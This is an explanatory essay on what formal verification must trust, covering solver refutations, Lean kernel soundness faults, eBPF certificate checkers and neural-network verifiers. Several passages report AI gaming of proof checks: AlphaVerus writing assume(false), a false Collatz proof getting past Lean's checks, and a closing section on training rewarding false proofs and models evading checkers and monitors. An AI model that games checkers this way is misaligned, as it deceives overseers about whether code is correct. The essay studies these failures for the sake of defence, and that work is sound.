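A refutation is necessary because a solver's two answers are not equally easy to check. If a solver reports that a formula is satisfiable, it can supply values that anyone can try. If it reports "unsatisfiable", which is the answer that verifies a program, there is nothing to inspect. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a small example of how a refutation solves this, in a format called LRAT. The formula has four clauses:

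1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The first step of the refutation adds the clause "x" and cites clauses 1 and 2. To check it, suppose x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. The second step cites this new clause with clauses 3 and 4. Since x is true, clause 3 requires y to be true, which makes clause 4 false, so no values satisfy the formula. The checker never has to search, because each step lists the clauses it needs in order.

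An annotated program, such as a Dafny program with its loop invariants, contains hints for a proof but not the proof itself, so the recipient has to run the verifier again and trust its solver.

A verification witness stores such hints in a separate file so that a different tool can rebuild the proof. In *Safeguarding AI-Based Software Development and Verification using Witnesses*, Beyer recommends witnesses for AI-generated code and for invariants suggested by AI. In one example, a C program adds up n numbers, each between 0 and 255, where n is at most 255. It then asserts that the sum s is at least the last number, v, and at most 65,025. The witness contains the invariant that s ≤ 255·i, i ≤ 255 and n ≤ 255, where i is how many numbers have been added so far.

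The validator confirms the invariant and can derive the second assertion from it, because 255 × 255 = 65,025. Beyer considers the invariant strong enough for the first assertion too, but the invariant alone also allows s = 0 and v = 5, so the validator must also use the fact that each pass adds v to a sum that was not negative. A witness therefore shortens the search but does not eliminate it, and a validator may fail to confirm a correct witness. But the recipient does not depend on the tool that produced the witness, and can try several validators. The 2024 software verification competition evaluated 16 validators.

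A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer. Namjoshi and Zuck's *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* uses sorting as an example. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 3, 5, 7 and the positions 2, 1, 3, which show where each element came from. The validator checks that the output is in order, that each element matches the input at the stated position, and that no position occurs twice. This takes time proportional to the length of the list. The same validator works for every sorting program, because it depends only on the specification.

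The sorting program may contain faults, but the validator will reject any wrong answer. Checking each answer can take much less work than proving the program correct for all inputs. Namjoshi and Zuck report that proving a 1,000-line compiler transformation correct took about 10,000 lines of Rocq and more than a person-year, while making such a transformation produce certificates took 200 lines and three person-weeks. However, the recipient learns whether the answer is right only after the run, which is acceptable for a calculation but too late for a program that might delete the wrong file.

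### Checking the proof or trusting the solver

Lean's proof kernel normally rechecks the whole proof, so a tactic can use an outside solver that no one has to trust. Some tactics are exceptions. Philipp notes that a recent verification of Microsoft's SymCrypt library used Lean tactics that run compiled code, so part of that check depends on the Lean compiler instead of the proof kernel.

Dafny and Verus normally accept Z3's answer without a proof, so their users must trust both Z3, a large program that developers keep changing, and the translation from source code into Z3's input.

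Philipp's project shows that a solver-based verifier does not have to work this way. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, extended Z3 to write a refutation with each "unsatisfiable" answer, and wrote two checkers for these refutations. The agents proved one checker correct in the proof assistant Isabelle and the other in Verus. When Verus verified 20 Rust packages, it sent 3,726 queries to Z3. Both checkers accepted the refutations for 3,710 of these, and a separate verified procedure for bit-vectors certified the other 16.

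Checking all the answers took about as long as the original verification, so the extra time can be moderate. The packages were 17 small examples and the project's own three checkers, so the results do not show how many queries from other Verus code the checkers could certify.

### The trusted components of one Dafny program

Certifying a solver's answers removes only the solver from the trusted computing base. Suppose Dafny accepts a version of `abs` whose postcondition requires the result to be at least zero and equal to either x or −x, and the recipient compiles it to C# and runs it. The recipient still has to trust Dafny's verifier and compiler, neither of which has a correctness proof (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025, *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*).

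A fault in any of the following components could make the acceptance worthless:

| Component | Example of a fault |
|---|---|
| Specification | The postcondition omits "equals x or −x", so a function that always returns 0 passes. |
| Axioms and skipped proofs | The code contains `assume false`, from which every later condition follows. |
| Language semantics | The verifier models integers as unbounded, but the program runs with 32-bit integers and returns a negative number for −2³¹. |
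| Verification condition generator | It omits the condition for the `else` branch, so Z3 never considers negative inputs. |
| Checker (here Z3) | The code returns x in both branches, but Z3 reports that no counterexample exists. |
| Compiler | It translates `0 − x` as `x`. |
| Runtime | The library for large integers subtracts incorrectly, or other code overwrites the result. |
| Hardware | A memory fault changes the sign of the result. |

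AI systems have already exploited skipped proofs. According to Philipp, a model in an earlier project, AlphaVerus, learned to satisfy Verus by writing `assume(false)`. A search of the source text can catch the obvious cases, but the effect of an axiom can be less obvious. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) shows that in the logical framework it uses, a single declaration can serve as a proof of every formula. The recipient must therefore decide which axioms a proof may use, and the producer must not be able to add any.

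A fault in the verification condition generator is particularly hard to notice because the proof is still valid. In proof-carrying code, the code's producer and its recipient run the same generator, so both may derive the same wrong formula. Philipp found a similar problem in Sundance, an SMT solver that produces proofs. A script first stated that x = 1, then withdrew this and stated that x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a valid proof that x cannot equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof because it correctly refuted the formula Sundance had produced. The checker can catch this error by reading the original problem itself and confirming that the proof uses only assumptions still in force.

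The code that reports a checker's result must also be trusted. In one test, Philipp's project swapped the commands for acceptance and rejection in a checker that Verus had verified. Verus accepted the altered version, which printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The original proof had covered the checker's decision but not the message it printed.

Testing the compiled program exercises the compiler, runtime and hardware together, so it can expose some of these faults even when the proof is valid. Vojdani's test of the Java absolute-value function did this.

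### Reducing what has to be trusted

Appel (2001), in *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, proposed removing the verification condition generator, which in one existing system had 23,000 lines of C. Instead, the consumer defines in logic what each processor instruction does and leaves out every step the policy forbids. A program is safe if, from every state it can reach, the definition allows a next step. The producer proves directly that the program is safe, along with any facts about types the proof needs.

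Appel and colleagues built a checker for Sparc processors. The consumer had to trust fewer than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for various Java virtual machines. Because the checker had been made so small, the specification was the largest part of the trusted code. It took 1,865 lines to state the safety property and the logic, including 1,005 to describe the effects of instructions.

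One can also prove the larger components correct. Nezamabadi and colleagues wrote a verification condition generator and a compiler for part of Dafny, and proved both correct in HOL4, another proof assistant. They tested both on a standard example, a recursive function that returns 91 for every input up to 100 and n − 10 for larger inputs. The resulting theorem about the compiled function does not depend on Z3 or the usual Dafny tools. However, they had to prove the verification conditions by hand, which they concede does not scale well.

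Even a verified compiler requires some trust. CompCert comes with a proof that if compilation succeeds and the C program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly code behaves in the same way. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines the remaining possible sources of wrong code, including errors in the formal models of C and of the assembly language, and the techniques the compiler uses to call external algorithms.

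In Philipp's project, the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, but people have to review only about 5,100 lines of specifications. However, the project's guarantees also depend on several thousand lines of code, mainly parsers, that no person has read. The evidence that this code is correct comes from tests and, for most of the parsers, comparison with a second implementation, both of which are weaker than a proof.

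### A checker verified in its own logic

It is natural to ask whether a checker could remove itself from the list by checking a proof of its own correctness. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what such a proof can establish. Let L be a consistent logic that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. The theorem says that L cannot prove its own consistency. In outline, the argument is:

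1. Construct a statement G that says "L has no proof of G".
2. If L had a proof of G, a computer could check that proof, so L could also prove "L has a proof of G". This contradicts G, so L would be inconsistent. Therefore, if L is consistent, it has no proof of G.
3. L can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself. It can therefore prove "if L is consistent, then G".
4. If L could also prove "L is consistent", it could prove G. By step 2, L would then be inconsistent.

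For a program that checks proofs in L to be correct, it must accept a proof only if every step follows the rules of L, and those rules must never lead to a contradiction. The first condition is an ordinary claim about a program, and L may well be able to prove it. The second is the consistency of L, which L cannot prove if it is consistent. A proof of consistency in L would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent logic proves every statement, including its own consistency.

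A stronger logic can prove that L is consistent, but then someone has to trust the stronger logic. In practice, people trust the logic of a proof assistant because mathematicians have studied its rules for a long time and found no contradiction.

Verifying a checker in its own logic is still worthwhile, because programmers are much more likely to make a mistake in the code than to discover a contradiction in a well-studied logic. The proof can rule out an implementation that confuses two variables or skips a condition. It therefore reduces the question of whether the program is correct to whether the logic's rules are consistent, and those rules are usually much shorter than the program.

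A more practical circularity also arises when a checker checks the proof of its own correctness. A checker that accepts everything will accept that proof, so another program should check it. Nezamabadi and colleagues mention a type checker for F\*, written in F\*, that can produce a record of how it checked itself, which Rocq can check. Similarly, Philipp's Rust checkers certify the Z3 answers used to verify them, but the Isabelle checkers also certify those answers.

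### Reading a certificate

A certificate applies to a particular piece of code, so if someone changes the code, even to fix an unrelated fault, the recipient needs to check the certificate again and perhaps obtain a new one. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, can identify the exact version. But a matching file does not prove that a remote service is running it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes this point about proofs that reveal only that some code has a certain property. A user who receives one still cannot tell whether the AI agent at the other end runs that code. Some processors have a protected area that can attest to the hash of the code running in it. This can link a running program to its certificate, but the recipient must then also trust the processor's manufacturer.

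The recipient should also read the property, not a summary such as "verified". For `abs`, this means checking which inputs the precondition permits and whether the postcondition determines the result. It is safest for the recipient to supply the specification, derive the verification condition independently, and take only the proof from the producer, because an AI system then cannot prove an easier statement instead.

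The assumptions are often the hardest part to find. Philipp's project attaches to each product a trust manifest that lists every axiom, skipped proof and unverified component, with a reason for each. A tool compares the listed axioms and skipped proofs with the code and reports any difference. The manifests are not yet signed by an outside party or linked to the hash of the compiled program, so a recipient still has to trust whoever delivers them.

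A certificate should name the versions of the verifier, solver, checker and compiler. Beyer's witness records its format version, the tool that produced it, and the file and line where the invariant applies. Philipp gives the exact revision of Verus, because a fault may affect only some versions. If someone later discovers such a fault, a recipient who has kept the code, the proof and this information can tell whether it affects the certificate, and can recheck the proof with a corrected tool.

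## Faults found in proof checkers and the defences

In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults in its proof kernel. Each fault allowed the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. A false statement implies every other statement, so someone who can prove `False` can also prove that any program meets any specification. Anyone holding Lean certificates from an untrusted source therefore had reason to check them again.

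Older proof assistants have had soundness faults too. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2025) recalls periodic reports of them in Rocq, whose developers keep a public list. Lean's designers chose a simpler proof kernel partly to avoid such faults, and nobody ever reported one in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 added kernel features, mainly for speed, and these introduced some faults. In 2026, AI models began to help find soundness faults. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of a falsehood in Rocq, and AI also helped find both Lean faults.

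### Two faults in Lean's proof kernel

Patrick Hulin found the first fault with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes for *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* in the Lean Language Reference. Exploiting it takes a malicious metaprogram, which is code, such as a tactic, that Lean runs while it builds a proof. A malicious metaprogram that runs in the same process as the proof kernel already has cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, so the developers concluded that the fault gave attackers nothing new.

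The Lean manual's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, whose author wants a valid proof but may make mistakes, from malicious ones, whose author tries to mislead the user or exploit bugs. Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that may be malicious. The recipient writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, exports it as plain data, and confirms that it proves that theorem. The proof kernel then checks the data without any of the author's code running alongside it, which stops the first fault.

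Comparator does not stop the second. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported the fault. The developers had a fix ready within an hour and released it as *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*.

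The false proof depended on a malformed definition. Lean normally checks a definition when it processes the source text, and the proof kernel checks it again. A metaprogram avoided the first check by sending the definition straight to the proof kernel, which discarded the malformed part without checking it. Because that part belonged to the definition, it was still there after Comparator exported the proof as data, and the proof kernel again discarded it unchecked.

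The proof also passed an outdated version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that nanoda, unlike Lean's kernel, did check the malformed part, but an unrelated fault kept it from detecting the problem. Jeremy Chen had already reported that fault, and a corrected nanoda was available a week before Gopinathan's report. Whoever or whatever constructed the proof had filled the part that Lean did not check with an expression that the old nanoda would accept.

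Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the correction to Lean, suggests that both faults were found in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them. De Moura says this "is going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting faults in proof kernels (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

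More faults had been found by the next release. The notes for *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* list 12 changes to the proof kernel and related code, including the two July corrections. Five fix soundness faults, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Comparator protects against three of these five faults. The other two, including the Collatz fault, can get a false proof past Comparator unless the recipient also uses an external checker such as nanoda.

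Security researchers now record these faults much like other software flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* lists the first July fault under a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* rates the Collatz fault's severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10. An attacker has to persuade the victim to build a malicious project or import a malicious library, but AI systems that exchange code and proofs may routinely build projects and import libraries they receive.

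### The checker proposed for the Linux kernel

A faulty checker inside an operating system can do more direct harm than one that accepts a false theorem. The 13 bugs that Cai and colleagues found in BCF's checker for eBPF certificates fall into four groups:

- One left some proof steps unchecked, so that the checker accepted whatever equation the certificate stated.
- Six were in proof rules that could derive false conclusions.
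- Four were missing checks on what a rule received.
- Two were memory errors in the checker's own code.

The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of the steps in the certificates for 361 of BCF's test files. The certificate for the program with the 800-byte buffer contains at least one, so BCF's checker had not fully established that the program is safe, although it is.

One of the false rules is that, if a is positive, y × a is less than x × a exactly when y is less than x. This is true of the mathematical integers, but machine arithmetic can wrap around. With signed 8-bit numbers, 64 × 2 becomes −128, which is less than 0 × 2, although 64 is not less than 0. The rule needed a condition that the products fit into the available bits. Cai and colleagues discovered the omission when they tried and failed to prove the rule correct. They then built a certificate that BCF's checker accepted for every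 formula, including plainly satisfiable ones. With such a certificate, an unsafe program could pass a safety check and run inside the Linux kernel.

Their replacement, Keel, reads the same certificates and comes with proofs in Lean of three guarantees:

1. Keel accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the formula it is meant to refute.
2. Its C code never performs an operation that C leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it reserves.
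3. Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input.

The third guarantee prevents an attacker from stalling the computer with a small certificate that takes a very long time to check. Keel starts with time and memory budgets proportional to the size of the input. It deducts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. Keel can therefore reject a valid certificate, as it also does when the Linux kernel cannot allocate memory. These false rejections reduce precision but not safety. No certificate exhausted a budget in the tests.

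The Linux kernel loaded the same 1,226 of the 1,588 program files in BCF's collection, and rejected the other 362, whether it used Keel or BCF's checker. On 1,891 separate certificates, Keel accepted the 1,522 that BCF's checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that BCF's checker rejected. Keel rejected the forged certificates, and it did not crash, hang or leak memory on 64 million certificates made by altering existing ones. Inside the Linux kernel, it was 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall and twice as fast on the slowest 1.4% of certificates. Its peak memory use for the median certificate was 13 KB, compared with 10 KB for BCF's checker.

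The two largest proofs, which connect the C code to its specification and to the resource limits, total about 65,000 lines for 6,600 lines of C, or roughly ten lines of proof per line of code. That is less than half the ratio for seL4. Adding a proof rule takes much less work, because Keel stores many of its rules in a table and each new one needs only a separate proof of correctness. Cai and colleagues added 13 rules in 633 lines of Lean without changing any C function.

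Keel still depends on the part of the eBPF verifier that constructs the formula, on the C compiler, and on a program that prints the verified code as C. It also depends on the formal descriptions of machine arithmetic, of the C fragment it uses and of the Linux functions it calls. Cai and colleagues list all of these but omit Lean's proof kernel, which checked the proofs. The July faults give little reason to doubt Keel, since exploiting them takes deliberate effort and Keel's developers were trying to prove something true, but anyone can now recheck the proofs with a corrected version of the kernel.

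Solvers have faults too, which matter when a verifier accepts their answers without a proof. In *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*, the company TBTL describes one in cvc5, the solver that BCF uses. While testing a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which prove facts about data without revealing the data, TBTL found that cvc5 reported no solution to the equation 2x + y = 4, although x = 0 and y = 4 is one. The solver had assumed without checking that x and y were single bits, which would limit the left side to at most 3. A verifier that relied on this answer could have accepted a flawed program. On February 27, 2026, cvc5's developers merged a correction that moved six lines of code.

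### Faults outside the proof

Even when the checker is correct and the proof is valid, code can have faults in parts the proof does not cover. Ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a compression library in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post by Gopinathan on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how a Claude agent searched the library for faults. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, for a total of 105 million runs.

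It found no memory errors in the proved application code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. When a program asked for an extremely large block of memory, the size calculation overflowed, so the runtime reserved a tiny block and could then write past its end. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. lean-zip's theorems assume that the runtime works correctly.

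The agent's other finding was a denial of service in the archive parser, which has no theorems. A 156-byte file could list an enormous size for its contents, and the parser tried to reserve that much memory without comparing the listed size with the size of the file. The program then ran out of memory and crashed.

Gopinathan considers the clean result for the proved code the remarkable one. It is good evidence that the code is memory-safe, though this is probably due more to Lean's type system than to the compression theorem. Most fuzzers look for crashes and illegal memory accesses, whereas the theorem rules out faults in which the program runs normally but returns the wrong data.

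Lean can also accept a false proof when a function's compiled code gives a different result from its logical definition. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a string function with this fault, which the company's researchers found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Because Lean can settle a statement by running compiled code, they could prove that the same result was both empty and not empty, and from that contradiction they "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. When a proof uses compiled code this way, Lean adds an axiom stating that the code's answer is correct. Here the axiom was false, though the proof kernel worked correctly.

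### Which defences stop which faults

The faults call for different defences:

| Fault | What stops or exposes it |
|---|---|
| First July fault in Lean | Exporting the proof as data |
| Collatz fault | A second checker without a matching fault |
| False rules in BCF's checker | Proving the checker correct |
| Wrong answer from a solver | Checking a proof of the answer, if the solver can supply one |
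| String function in Lean | Reading the list of axioms |
| Memory error in Lean's runtime | Testing the compiled program |

Exported data cannot run a program or alter the checker's memory, so exporting a proof prevents attacks that rely on either, but the export itself has to be safe. According to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, its guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, the sandbox confines the untrusted code and the recipient has not already compiled any hostile files, which might have changed the trusted statement of the theorem. Lean's proof kernel must also be correct. If the recipient turns on nanoda as well, only one of the two checkers has to be correct.

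A second checker protects well against accidents, since two unrelated faults would have to affect the same proof. It protects less well against an adversary, who can look for a proof that exploits faults in both checkers, as happened with the Collatz proof. Each checker the recipient adds still makes the attack harder, provided that the checkers are independent. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as Lean's proof kernel because its treatment of the relevant definitions was ported from Lean's. Recipients also have to keep every checker up to date, or an attacker can use faults that are already public.

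The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, now includes a test based on the Collatz fault, and current versions of Lean, nanoda and lean4lean reject it. In June 2026, the collection had 102 valid proofs that a checker should accept and 49 invalid ones that it should reject. Kiota, a new Rust checker written from scratch, gave no wrong verdicts in the results that the Arena published in August, but it returned no verdict on five tests, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations. A checker that passes every test may still have faults that the tests don't cover.

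Proving the checker correct also guards against unknown faults, as far as the proof extends. Carneiro wrote the checker lean4lean in Lean so that it could be proved correct there, and the attempt has already exposed one soundness fault in Lean's proof kernel. lean4lean can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and takes only 20–50% longer than the original kernel. Its verification is still incomplete, and the largest gap in the theory is inductive types, which define data such as lists and trees by the ways of building them. The Collatz fault was in the handling of these types. Candle, a proof assistant co-authored by Kumar, has a simpler logic and a proof kernel that is already verified.

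A simpler logic leaves less to get wrong. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) argues for the design of LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. LCF makes "theorem" a protected data type, and only the functions that implement the logic's rules can create theorems. All other code, however complicated, has to call those functions to produce a theorem. The proof kernel of HOL Light, which follows this design, is about 500 lines long. Lean's is much larger, partly because it handles inductive types and evaluates recursive functions itself. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson responds to the Collatz proof with lessons about what a proof kernel should contain, but acknowledges that Isabelle, which Paulson helped to create, has also had soundness faults.

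An LCF-style system doesn't need to store proofs, because only its inference rules can create a theorem. Paulson considers the huge stored proofs in Lean and Rocq unnecessary, but they seem worth the space for certificates from an untrusted source. A stored proof lets the recipient use nanoda or any other checker without running the author's code. Without one, the recipient has to rerun the author's proof script or have the system record each step, which amounts to storing the proof. A system can have both a small logic and stored proofs, and the combination looks better than either alone.

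Lean's developers are restricting what the existing proof kernel accepts. According to the notes for *Lean 4.34.0-rc2 (2026-08-21)*, the kernel now rejects a broader class of irregular inductive definitions in which its checks could miss a problem.

Recording assumptions exposes some false proofs with almost no extra work. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list for the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem includes the axiom about compiled code. A recipient who permits only the standard axioms will reject that proof. The list did not expose the false Collatz proof, because that proof relied on a fault in the proof kernel and needed no extra axiom.

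A fault can also affect products that are already certified. Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires formal proof at its highest level. Brossard points out that if a product's evidence had come from an affected version of Lean, nobody should rely on that evidence until a corrected version has rechecked the proofs.

### A wager on the next false proof

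Training may reward AI systems for finding these faults. If the checker that decides the rewards has a fault, a false proof can earn the same reward as a valid one. Suppose a model can validly prove 30% of its training problems. A proof of `False` would let it "solve" all of them, so once the model found one, training would strongly favour using it. Training only on accepted proofs, as Wilf and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this, because it relies on the checker being sound. A developer could reduce the risk by rechecking a sample of the accepted proofs with a different checker that isn't used to decide rewards.

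In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator could also deceive experts. One is a formal methods researcher with a background in security, and the other writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. The researcher wins if, within a year, somebody publishes such a proof and its flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover, even though at least two experienced Lean programmers have examined and discussed the proof. The flaw may be a subtle mistake in the specification or a fault in Lean itself. Both specialists expect further soundness faults and expect AI systems to exploit them.

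The researcher argues that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on proofs, that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that nobody can guarantee the security of a system this complicated. The researcher adds that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean faults it reported by looking for them, or whether some turned up when a model cheated during training. The two specialists share a more serious worry that a model that has learned to get false proofs past both a checker and the systems that monitor it may also have learned to deceive people.

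The metaprogrammer thinks experts have the advantage once they become suspicious. They can examine an exported proof in a fresh copy of Lean without running the author's code, and write tools to inspect it in many ways. A false proof that the kernel accepts will probably look wrong in at least one of them. For example, when someone rewrites the malformed definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean's normal processing also tends to use a few distinctive functions, which reviewers can search for. The metaprogrammer concedes that this gets harder if a small exploit is buried in an enormous proof, and models can now write proofs of many millions of lines.

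The Collatz proof partly supports both sides. It got past Comparator and an independent checker, and three days passed before Gopinathan's report. But according to the researcher, anyone who reviewed the proof could tell that it was a cheat, and so could Claude. A claim to settle a famous problem also invites suspicion, whereas two experts might never read a false proof that an ordinary program is correct.

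The metaprogrammer's case is strongest for faults in Lean, since those leave traces that tools can detect. It is weaker for mistakes in specifications, as the metaprogrammer partly admits. A proof of a wrong specification is still valid, so only a close reading of the theorem would reveal the mistake, and the faulty specifications in CLEVER went uncorrected until AI agents flagged them. If the researcher wins the bet, the reason therefore seems more likely to be a wrong specification than a fault in the proof kernel.

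## Programs learned from data

Verifiers for ordinary code rely on structure the programmer put there, such as functions and variables with a clear purpose. A trained neural network is also a program, but its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the data. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2025), proving properties of networks in a proof assistant is infeasible because networks are huge and have no meaningful parts to reason about separately. Daggitt (2026) adds that even writing a network down may crash the proof assistant.

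Neural networks are in one respect easier to verify than ordinary code. A typical image classifier or controller has no loops. It performs a fixed sequence of calculations and stops, so verifying it doesn't require loop invariants, and the theorems of Turing and Rice don't rule out a complete verifier.

Deciding what to prove is harder. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a cat", which is why people train networks to recognise cats. Most specifications for image classifiers instead require local robustness, which means that the network gives the same answer for a given image and every image that differs from it by at most ε in each pixel.

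### A network with two neurons

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple function to it, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Consider a network that returns

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is the absolute-value function again. Suppose the specification is that f(x) ≤ 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1.

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, passes intervals through the network as the eBPF verifier does through a program. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1] never outputs more than 1. Both x and −x lie in [−1, 1], so the method bounds each ReLU's output by [0, 1] and the sum by [0, 2]. A verifier checking that the output is at most 1 would reject this correct network, because the intervals don't record that the two neurons' outputs can never both be positive.

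Linear relaxation keeps some of this information by bounding each neuron with a straight line in x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. Similarly, ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, x cancels and leaves f(x) ≤ 1, which proves the property.

Straight lines are not always enough. If we change the plus to a minus, the network returns g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Suppose the specification is that g(x) ≤ x. The verifier now needs a lower bound for ReLU(−x), and the best ones are the lines −ax with a between 0 and 1. They give

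g(x) − x ≤ (x + 1)/2 + ax − x.

At x = 0, the right side equals 1/2 for every a, so no choice of a proves that g(x) − x ≤ 0.

Case splitting proves both properties. If x ≥ 0, the first neuron returns x and the second returns 0, so f(x) = x and g(x) = x. If x ≤ 0, the first returns 0 and the second returns −x, so f(x) = −x and g(x) = x. The network is linear within each case, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate anything. Even plain intervals now prove that f(x) ≤ 1, since on [0, 1] they give [0, 1] + [0, 0] = [0, 1].

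The same idea works for any ReLU network over the real numbers if the property consists of linear inequalities. Once a verifier has chosen a case for every neuron, a standard algorithm can decide whether the property holds for that combination. There are finitely many combinations, so a sound and complete verifier exists. But n neurons can have 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

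Practical verifiers use branch and bound to reduce the number of cases. They compute bounds on the network's output and stop if these prove the property. Otherwise they split one neuron or input range into two cases and repeat. Neurons whose input is always positive or always negative never need splitting. The worst case is still hard, because 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, can be translated into a question about a ReLU network with one hidden layer. A verifier that stops before reaching an answer is therefore incomplete because of limited computation. More computation would eventually settle the question, whereas by Gödel's theorem no amount of computation can settle every such question about programs in general.

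### What verifiers proved in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the annual competition for these tools, which had 13 tools and 3,373 tasks in its main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 94% of the tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple tool that computes linear bounds but never splits found 544 proofs. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because the creators of several benchmarks had removed tasks that simple bounds could prove.

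The winner's results on six of the benchmarks were:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier for chatbots | 4,000 | Same class for everything in a region around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 139 | 38 | 23 |
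| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Local robustness | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size alone doesn't determine difficulty. The verifier settled every task for VGG-16 but only 61.5% for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply computed values together and use functions that aren't made of straight pieces, so splitting neurons into two cases doesn't make the network linear. These transformers had already been simplified to make them easier to verify, and classified only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

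The 418 proofs and 662 refutations for the sentence classifier don't directly show how it treats real sentences, because of how the property was specified. Each sentence and several rewordings were turned into lists of 30 numbers, and the specification covered the smallest box around them. A counterexample is a point in that box that the network misclassifies, but there may be no sentence at that point. Even when the whole box is proved, another rewording may lie outside it.

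False rejections can also make it hard to compare two networks. Ladner and colleagues report tests of two image classifiers on 10,000 images each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier proved the smaller network robust on 66.0% of the images and timed out on 6.6%. It proved the larger network robust on 60.3% and timed out on 14.3%. If the networks were robust on every image that timed out, the totals would be 72.6% and 74.6%, and the larger network would be more robust.

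Networks can be trained to be easier to verify. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses theorems showing that networks exist for which even interval analysis is precise enough, but the known construction probably produces exponentially large networks. The tool ReluSplitter does the reverse, rewriting a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

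Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, sometimes only because a counterexample was missing or invalid. The winner gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which two researchers built with Claude Code in two months, came second and gave none.

A false proof usually goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. The entrant ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, including the 77 that the winner could not resolve. But the benchmark's creators had removed most tasks with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. A certificate for each proof would show whether it is correct, and the organisers hope eventually to require one.

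### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

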